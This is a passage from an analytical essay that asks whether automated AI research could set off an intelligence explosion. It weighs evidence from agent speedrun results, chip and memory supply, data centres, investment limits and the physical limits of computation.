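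AI agents have so far found smaller improvements than Muon, which humans invented. METR let six AI models work on an already highly optimized version of the speedrun, with up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

Agents have done better on a version of the contest that counts training steps and restricts changes mostly to the optimizer. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company, which sells computing power for AI, then gave 18 models up to eight days each on eight chips. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps, which is 82% of the way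 from the 3,290-step starting point to a human record claim of 2,600. But the leading models mostly used known techniques. The contest uses only a 124-million-parameter model, so these results don't show whether the changes would help a larger one.

In *AutoData* (2026), an agent searched over a few hundred steps for better ways to select training data, testing each on a small GPT-2 model. The resulting recipes beat human-designed ones and also worked on models of several other sizes. This is encouraging for Davidson's view, but the filtering study found that a benefit from data selection could disappear with enough compute.

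*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports a similar limit on originality. Its agents improved three training recipes under fixed budgets by combining and adapting known methods, but proposed nothing as novel as the Transformer. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that training large models is especially hard for agents because testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. They expect each generation of AI to quickly find the improvements it can, and progress then to level off until a better model arrives.

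Small improvements could still add up, because a fixed stock of chips can run many small tests. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small model in two days, at roughly five minutes per test. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. If each improvement raised efficiency by 1.5% and their effects multiplied, 47 of them would double it. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the effects of improvements often don't multiply. Four changes to the Transformer that should have given a 3.55-fold gain together gave only a 1.33-fold gain.

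## Supply data: how fast chips, memory and power can grow

The ceilings on research calculated earlier assume a fixed stock of chips, but Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Ten years of growth at that rate would raise the ceilings more than 100,000-fold, but an intelligence explosion that lasted six months would end before most of the new chips arrived.

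### Chip growth over six months

The figure of 3.3 is an average that includes an exceptional year, 2023, when the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock must also fall towards 2.5-fold, which seems to be happening. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over a year in a November 2026 analysis. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

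Suppose that AI takes over research on 1 January and the acceleration lasts until the end of June. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, it grows about 1.8-fold in those six months. Many of the new chips arrive late in the period, so the chips that existed on 1 January do about 73% of the computation. At the more recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, the stock grows about 1.6-fold and the original chips do about 78%.

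Most of the new chips would already be in production on 1 January. Epoch AI estimates that factories make a chip's logic circuits about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Installation then takes between a few weeks and three months, judging by the cloud company CoreWeave. A chip started on 1 January would therefore come into use between May and July. Even if AI systems ordered more chips on their first day, and a factory had room to make them, the order would contribute little to a six-month acceleration.

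### Which component is scarce

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic and also does the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

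The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the three components. The third column shows how much of the 2025 supply went to the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon).

| Component | Supply | Share taken in 2025 | Time before the chip ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 3.2–3.5 million wafers for chips made in 2025 | about 12% | 16 weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | $18 billion in 2024, $35 billion in 2025 | over 90% | at least 8 weeks |
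| Advanced packaging | 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later, 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025 | over 90% | 8 weeks |

The shares indicate that AI companies could increase their supply of logic at most about eightfold by outbidding other buyers, which would leave less for phones and computers. They already buy almost all the packaging and HBM. Every AI chip needs all three, so extra logic would be of little use without more packaging and HBM.

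The component that limits AI chip supply has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and nearly doubled it again in 2025, which eased the shortage. Memory then became scarce, partly because newer chips use more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. Memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

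Memory is still the component in shortest supply in late 2026. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027.

The memory shortage has continued even though, by May 2026, large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the ASML machines to equip them. If the shortage lasts through 2027, expanding memory production takes more than a year and a half even when buyers will pay for it.

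The supply of advanced logic chips may be the next constraint. Rubin and other new chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, so AI will need a larger share of capacity at the most advanced factories. AI chip companies have so far been able to outbid phone makers for that capacity.

None of these shortages has stopped growth. Packaging capacity in 2025 averaged about twice its 2024 level, while the computing power of newly installed chips rose 2.7-fold. Much of the difference presumably came from chips that do more computation per package. Even with supply bottlenecks, growth has so far been two- to threefold a year, which is slow only compared with how fast software might improve.

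### Data centres and electricity

Finished chips need buildings and power. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

American data centres have kept pace with chip production so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, the same as the long-run growth in the stock of chips. SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 200,000 in less than six months, which suggests that expanding an existing site can be much faster than starting a new one.

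Electricity may be harder to expand. The Daily Star cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that US data centres will be 44 gigawatts short between 2025 and 2028, which is 23 times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Many power stations have been proposed, but the projects waiting for a grid connection total nearly twice the country's installed capacity.

The evidence for late 2026 points more to memory than to electricity as the main bottleneck, although some accounts name electricity as the main one in the West. If a shortage of power for data centres were the tightest constraint, chips should be piling up in warehouses, but CoreWeave's installation time fell from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. That is only one company, and power could become scarcer than memory before 2028.

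### Horinger: plenty of power, few chips

China has abundant electricity, but a shortage of chips limits the computing power of its AI data centres. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest for AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. This is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

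The buildings and power supply could support more chips. About a quarter of the racks in the surrounding development zone are reportedly empty. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site uses about 113,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computation per unit of energy. China could make up the difference by using more electricity, if Huawei could make enough chips.

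Huawei can't match Nvidia's output, mainly because it has too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. The gap should narrow to 11-fold by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same two years. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

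Construction is also slow. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation, and a similar one at another Huawei site will take an estimated 18 months. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow by about 74% by early 2028. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at another project in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on how many Huawei can produce. DeepSeek intends to use them to serve customers and has no current plans to train models on them.

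Horinger shows that a country can have the land, power and political will and still be several years away from having the chips. It does not show that scarce hardware prevents an acceleration, because no company has yet automated its research.

### Taking chips from customers

A company could immediately increase its research compute by ceasing to serve customers and giving those chips to its researchers, but the gain would be modest. Based on the spending figures given earlier, this would have raised research compute by 36% at OpenAI in 2024 and by 66% at Anthropic in 2025. If the company's compute then grew for six months at the same rate as the world's stock of chips, its research compute would reach 2.5 to 3 times its starting level. In the constant-elasticity model, the ceiling on the pace of research rises by the same factor, so a ceiling of 6 times today's pace would become 15 to 18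 times today's pace.

A company can do this only once, and it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. That loss is also growing. The price of renting chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI expects a "compute crunch" if current trends in AI use continue.

Other companies' chips are a larger reserve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. A leader with OpenAI's share could in principle multiply its compute seven- to tenfold by acquiring the rest, without anyone making another chip. Anthropic has already rented the whole of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a little over a million H100s at the end of 2025, so this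 contract may have increased its compute by more than a quarter.

This reserve also explains how the leading companies have grown faster than the chip industry. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Within five years, they would hold about 80%. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

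### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI progress. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks that AI can complete. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at almost the same rate.

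Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency then improves according to the Jones equation, except that the only research input is experimental compute. When compute grows steadily, efficiency settles into growing at r times the same rate, which gives

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of compute

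Here ε is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. If ε and r are constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. In this model, companies need chips both to train AI models and to find better algorithms.

To check whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use much the same algorithms, so differences between them should come mostly from compute. A single ε of about 0.45 fits both families well over roughly four orders of magnitude. At that ε, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The fit flattens somewhat for the largest models, and most of the time horizons came from converting benchmark scores instead of running METR's own tasks.

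The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025. In it, compute stays close to its trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI reaches a time horizon of one month at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening in the largest models is real, all the delays are longer, and a one-week time horizon at 50% arrives seven years late instead of two.

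The result can't count as evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because the model excludes one by assumption. Compute is its only research input, so adding a million AI researchers would have no effect. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and present the forecast as valid only until such an explosion begins. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

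The strict link between compute and progress has also weakened. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, roughly 60% faster than the trend in the study. If compute alone explained this, its exponential growth rate should also have risen by about 60%. OpenAI's compute growth went from about 3.3-fold to fourfold a year, which raises that rate by only about 16%. Something else probably contributed, such as reasoning training, better data or help from AI itself. A slowdown in compute might therefore slow progress less than the model predicts.

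METR's original paper on the time horizon, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, though more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. It also expected AI to automate much of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon. If that automation comes before compute growth slows, the long delays in the forecast may never occur.

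### Could AI speed up the supply of chips?

All these growth rates come from an industry run by people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, followed by explosive industrial growth. It predicts that fields that rely on reasoning and simulation would speed up the most, while those that need slow or expensive experiments would lag.

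Chip design is among the faster parts of the supply chain to improve because engineers already do most of it in software. Better designs can also ease a shortage of components. Nvidia's growing lead over Huawei in computing power per gigabyte of memory shows how much design can matter when memory is scarce. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If AI systems that design chips achieved five years of such gains in one, each dollar would buy about 3.7 times as much computation.

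Those gains would apply only to new chips. Even if AI produced a perfect design on the first day, the first chips would start running five to seven months later, given the production and installation times above. A faulty first version would add several more months. Some design changes also need new manufacturing methods. For example, Huawei is relying on stacking logic circuits vertically to get around the limits of its older factories, and it does not expect the first Ascend chip of this kind until 2030.

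Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because running agents depends heavily on memory and on links between chips. If this continues, the number of AI researchers that the hardware can support will grow faster than the computing power available for their experiments, which would worsen the shortage of experimental compute.

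Chip production is much harder to speed up than chip design. AI might increase the output of existing factories by reducing the share of faulty chips or scheduling machines better, but past some point, more output requires new factories and more lithography machines. A chip factory is far more complex than a data centre, and Huawei needs 18 months to two years to build one. Even if AI management and robots halved that time, the first new factories would open about a year after the acceleration began, and they would need their machines by then.

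Cunningham and colleagues add that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit future compute. AI could relax each of these limits, but more slowly than it improves software. AI-built factories would not produce anything in time to affect an acceleration that lasted six months, but one that lasted five years could depend on them.

### Four possible effects

Hardware supply could prevent an intelligence explosion only if AI researchers can't substitute for experimental compute. In that case, progress would follow the supply of chips, however many researchers a company had. If growth in compute then fell from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would improve about 23% more slowly. Supply data can't be used to test whether the condition holds, because it depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. Estimates of that elasticity from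 company records support opposite conclusions.

The claim that supply limits would delay the start of an intelligence explosion is much easier to defend. Suppose the first AI system able to take over research needs 100 times the effective compute of today's best. If compute quadruples and algorithms triple in efficiency each year, companies get there in just under two years. If both growth rates halve, it takes almost four. This delay doesn't depend on how research works after automation. The explosion that follows could be just as fast, or even faster because the company would start with more chips.

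Hardware could also limit the speed of research, but the limit would rise as the stock of chips grows. If a fixed stock limits research to 6 times today's pace, 2.5-fold growth over a year would raise the limit to 15 times, provided that research gets its usual share of the new chips. Some of that gain would offset the growing difficulty of research.

A burst of software progress could end early for the same reason. It could use up the improvements that small tests can find and then stall until the company has more compute. If chip production kept growing, the stall would probably last months or a few years. It would last much longer if a war or a trade embargo cut off the supply of chips, since so few companies make the critical components.

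## Financial data: what AI research costs and who can pay

By May 2026, chip buyers were offering to pay for their suppliers' production lines, so the shortages then did not come from a lack of money. But AI spending has grown so large that it could soon reach financial limits, and much of it depends on revenue that AI has not yet generated.

### Building, training and running

Building data centres is by far the largest cost. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect roughly $760 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google,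 Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, so $760 billion would be an increase of about 85%.

Together with Oracle, they had also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it can't be compared directly with a year's capital spending.

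Only part of this money pays for AI research, because the companies also run cloud services, search engines and social networks. They also rent data centres to AI developers, so adding OpenAI's compute bill to Microsoft's construction costs would count some chips twice.

Training a leading model costs far less. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says renting an H100 chip costs about $2 an hour. At that price, the GPT-4.5 training run described earlier would have cost between $175 million and $800 million. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. After two more years of growth at that rate, a leading model's training run would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion. That may be too high, since GPT-5's final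 run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

The cost of running AI researchers is newer and harder to estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days. The same money would rent 50 H100s around the clock.

If 3,000 researchers each used this much, the total would be $1.8 billion a year, less than 4% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. Even if research got only half of that compute, the total would be about 7% of research compute, far below the roughly half that Cunningham and colleagues' spending test requires, even on generous assumptions. The 7% is a rough estimate because a few heavy users could push the average far above the median, while list prices probably overstate what running the models costs OpenAI.

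AI labour is still cheap compared with the hardware it works with. The Korea Times compares this to the Manhattan Project, which cost almost $2 billion. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, accounted for 4% of that, and the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%, so the total would have hardly changed if the physicists had worked for free. Free AI labour would likewise save an AI company little if its experiments can't get cheaper, but AI researchers may be able to reduce the compute their own work requires.

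### The road to 5% of world output

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the four companies' capital spending in 2026 is about 0.6% of it. The table shows what happens if this spending keeps rising by 85% a year while world output grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

| Year | Capital spending of the four companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.76 trillion | 0.6% |
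| 2027 | $1.4 trillion | 1.1% |
| 2028 | $2.6 trillion | 2.0% |
| 2029 | $4.8 trillion | 3.5% |
| 2030 | $9.0 trillion | 6.2% |

These four companies' spending would pass 5% of world output a little over three and a half years from now, or in almost six years if it rose by 50% a year instead. Investment of all kinds, including houses, roads and factories, makes up roughly a quarter of world output, so at 5% the four companies would account for about a fifth of all investment.

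5% is not a hard economic limit, and governments have spent much larger shares of national income on wars. But a company can't fund spending on that scale from the profits of an advertising or cloud business. The Next Web reports that the building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and construction than they take in. They have to cover the difference with savings, borrowing or sales of new shares.

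### Short of money or short of chips?

Money is the constraint when chips are for sale but a company can't afford them. If no more chips are available, offering more money mostly raises the price.

How much compute extra spending buys depends on how strongly chip supply responds to price. Suppose a 1% rise in the price of chips increases the number sold by e%. If all buyers together double their spending, the number of chips rises by a factor of 2^(e/(1+e)). At e = 0, the price doubles and buyers get no extra chips. At e = 1 they get 41% more, and at e = 3 they get 68% more. Over six months e must be close to zero, because a chip takes about that long to make and install. Over several years e is larger, because high prices pay for new factories.

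Chip rents help show whether money or hardware is the tighter constraint. If AI companies were running out of money, chips would stand idle and rents would fall. Todd reports that rents used to fall by about 30% a year but rose sharply in early 2026. Together with sold-out memory, this rise suggests that the leading companies were short of hardware. A start-up or university facing the same rents may well be short of money.

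The price of compute could go much higher. Todd expects that as AI improves, compute will cost about as much as the work it can do is worth. One H100 can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each did work worth $50 an hour, roughly what US office staff earn, the chip could rent for up to $500 an hour, 250 times the rate when Todd was writing. He thinks extra AI workers would keep most of their value because all the world's chips could run only about 100 million of them.

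At such prices, a company on a fixed budget would lose most of its compute even if the total number of chips stayed the same. The chips would go to whoever valued them most, and a company that expected to automate AI research might outbid everyone else. Higher spending would then do little to increase the total supply of chips, but it could greatly increase one company's share.

### The rising price of progress

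Garicano and Imas (2026), in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?*, compare AI progress with research spending and find that progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of AI that improves itself. From this they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises their argument.

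The rising price is plausible, since training costs have risen. The inference from a rising price to "no explosion" is weaker. In the Jones model, ideas get harder to find whether r is above or below 1, so costs would rise both when progress is about to accelerate and when it is about to slow down.

Dollars are also a poor measure of research effort when prices change. A company that pays its staff more or bids against rivals for chips spends more per unit of progress, even if ideas are no harder to find.

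The choice of unit can also make the price rise. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each extra point takes about 15% more training compute if algorithms stay the same, so the cost per point would climb steeply even if research had become no harder.

Hindustan Times reports an estimate by Epoch AI, based on five benchmarks, that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The price falls fastest for the newest abilities, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% after two years. Some of the decline comes from competition, which cuts the premium that a developer can charge for a new ability. Some may come from developers tuning their models to well-known benchmarks. Still, past research spending went mostly to paying people and renting chips, so it is a poor guide to the cost of an AI workforce whose price falls this fast.

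Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more pessimistic and thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues find a gap of less than a factor of two, between 9% and 15% per index point. Current data are evidently consistent with both, though neither calculation shows that the loop already sustains itself.

Doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to a calculation by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that The Korea Times cites. Density still doubled at a fairly steady pace for decades because chip sales paid for growing research teams, so an industry can sustain rising research costs if its income rises too.

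### How better AI could pay for more chips

The growth model by Davidson and colleagues combines this economic loop with a technological one, in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. If the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

A stripped-down version with a single technology shows how much difference money can make. Suppose AI does all the research, and each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency eventually earns enough to buy η% more chips. The number of AI researchers then rises by (1 + η)%, since there are more chips and each one does more. If research needs nothing but AI labour, the condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to

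r × (1 + η) > 1

With r at 0.7, progress on fixed hardware would slow down. It accelerates if η is above 0.43.

The effect is larger when research also needs experiments. Suppose experimental compute has two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, and better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. New chips then add to both AI labour and experiments, and the condition for an explosion becomes r × (1/3 + η) > 1. With their central r of 1.89 for language models, an explosion is impossible on fixed hardware, but η has to reach only 0.2, which means each doubling of efficiency would have to bring in about 15% more chips. With the r of 0.96 that they got from OpenAI's inputs, each doubling would have to bring in about 63% more. Both figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute.

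The loop through income could therefore make progress accelerate in a case where it otherwise would not. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50% that the software loop can sustain an acceleration by itself, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, the loop that depends most directly on investment. These odds are judgements. The piece also draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors on the growth model, so the piece and the model don't independently confirm each other.

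The economic loop is the most likely to work but also the slowest, because a better model has to attract paying customers and their money then has to be turned into working chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. That is implausible for an economic loop, which depends on building factories and power stations. Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, and the paper argues that economic models have neglected this case.

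That is a reason to read the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth explodes within six years, as a forecast of rapidly rising growth and to disregard the infinite growth at the end. The simulation is calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, from years when investors supplied much of the money. If they stopped, income from AI would have to replace their funding.

### Revenue and what investors expect of it

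Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, according to Todd. In early 2026 it was growing 8-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026, and would grow 81-fold in a year at that pace. Todd doubted that the pace could last, because there wasn't enough compute to serve so many new customers.

The growth of these totals can speed up even if no company's growth does. Suppose one company has 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while its rival has 10% and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company's share of the total rises. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing at about these rates, so the accelerating growth of their combined revenue is weak evidence that revenue from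 better AI is accelerating.

The economist Robin Hanson later took a much gloomier view. His Overcoming Bias post *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* asserts that revenue from AI customers has levelled off far below what would justify current spending, and mentions fears of a crash followed by big cuts in AI development. The post gives no figures. It could be right about late 2026 without contradicting Todd's numbers for the start of the year.

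If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10% a year, $760 billion of capital spending has to bring in roughly $200 billion a year after running costs. Five years of spending at that level would require about $1 trillion a year. This rough estimate is too high, because buildings outlast chips and some of the money supports older businesses. But spending is still rising, and investors are paying now for income they expect several years from now.

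In *Del auge de la IA al colapso económico*, Goldin describes a $2.4 trillion AI expansion that rests on soaring debt and inflated valuations, and he considers a collapse inevitable. He also expects little help from economic growth. Manufacturing, law, banking and similar fields make up about a fifth of the British and American economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%.

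If that is right, the economic loop is weak in the long run, because spending on AI can't keep rising in an economy that barely grows. Slow growth matters less over the next few years, because AI's share of world output could rise eightfold, from 0.6% to 5%, even if the economy didn't grow.

The kinds of tasks AI gets better at may matter more than either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from broad ones useful across the economy. Algorithms could improve quickly while broad capabilities lag behind. Overcoming Bias makes a similar point: a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics would not get rich, because the world buys little mathematical consulting. An AI that excelled at AI research and not much else could drive a software feedback loop but earn very little from customers. Investors might finance it anyway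 if they expected broad capabilities to follow.

### If investment falls

AI computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold over the past year, so chips added then make up about 62% of the total. If capital spending rises by another 85% and chips become 30% more cost-effective, capacity will grow about 2.5-fold in the next year. With the same improvement in chips, it would grow 1.8-fold if spending stayed flat and 1.4-fold if spending halved. These estimates ignore chips wearing out and the months between payment and installation.

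A fall in investment before AI has taken over research would therefore mainly cause delay. In the earlier example, a system needs 100 times today's effective compute. With algorithms still tripling in efficiency each year, companies would reach that level in 2.3 years if compute grew 2.5-fold a year and in 3.2 years if it grew 1.4-fold. The delay would be longer if a lack of experiments also slowed algorithmic progress, or if the slump forced developers to lay off researchers.

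A crash after that point would affect a software intelligence explosion much less. The chips would already be in place, and running them for six months costs little compared with building them. Half of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $25 billion, which a large technology company could cover even in a bad year. Rents would probably fall as weaker companies gave up their chips, and a rival with cash could take over those chips, so the richest company could speed up even if the industry as a whole slowed.

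Money could prevent an intelligence explosion only if software progress alone can't sustain one and reinvested income from AI has to make up the difference. Investors who lost patience could then stop the process, since neither better algorithms nor the existing chips would be enough to sustain it. Under the same conditions, an explosion could also end early if AI stopped improving in ways that customers would pay for. Money's effect on the speed of an explosion is harder to separate from that of hardware. When chip rental prices rise, a company with a fixed budget does its research more slowly, but someone else uses the chips it gives up.

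## Physical calculations: energy, delays, data and the distance to the limits

More money would not remove the technical limits on AI progress. Some of them already slow AI development, and others are many orders of magnitude away.

### The minimum energy for computation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. A computer at temperature T must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

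Nvidia's H100 does about 10^15 16-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. That is about 240 million times Landauer's bound, but the bound is the minimum energy for erasing one bit, and each operation erases many. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers to get one 16-bit result discards about 16 bits, because the result alone doesn't reveal both inputs. At 16 erasures per operation, the H100 uses about 15 million times the minimum energy.

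In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume that an 8-bit operation takes about 10 erasures, which would allow 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. They estimate that current chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. Ten erasures is optimistic for any of today's kinds of circuit, since even a bare 4-bit multiplier must switch about 30 transistors per operation.

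The bound applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could therefore in principle use less energy, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

### How far present chip technology can go

Almost all current processors use CMOS technology, and its energy efficiency limits are much closer than Landauer's. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated them by adding two kinds of energy use.

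The first is switching transistors. A transistor that used only the minimum energy would be unreliable, because random heat could flip its bits. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules per switch, roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's bound. (They give the bound itself as 4 × 10^−21 joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but this hardly matters for such a wide range.)

The second use of energy is charging the wires between transistors. The energy needed rises with the length of the wire and the square of the voltage. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 6 × 10^−13 joules, nearly as much as the H100 uses for one 16-bit operation.

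Their central estimate for the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that the energy needed for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times what the H100 achieves. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

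Chips have closed a little of this gap since 2023. Nvidia's B200 does about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, which leaves a gap of about 130-fold. The B200 also does 4-bit operations, but only about four times as fast as 16-bit ones, rather than the 16 times expected from the square rule. The remaining gap for 4-bit operations is therefore about 500-fold.

Energy also limits how cheap computation can become. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity. Even if H100s were free, computation on them would be only 11 times cheaper. Further savings would require cheaper electricity or more efficient chips.

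All of this concerns chips that companies have yet to build, so it would not slow a software intelligence explosion.

### Why a training run can't be arbitrarily short

In each step of training, a model processes a batch of text, and the system calculates how to adjust the model's parameters to improve its predictions. This calculation passes through the model's layers in order and then back again. A company can divide the work within a step among many chips, but it has to run the steps one after another because each step uses the parameters adjusted in the previous one.

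Delays make almost no difference to current training runs, where a matrix multiplication typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimate that a single message between machines takes about one microsecond, and they measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100.

If delays were the only obstacle, a training run of a million steps could take a little over an hour, by a rough calculation. Suppose a model has 100 layers with two matrix multiplications each. Each step then needs 400 multiplications in sequence, 200 in the forward pass and 200 in the backward pass. If each multiplication takes 10 microseconds, including communication, a step takes 4 milliseconds and a million steps take 4,000 seconds.

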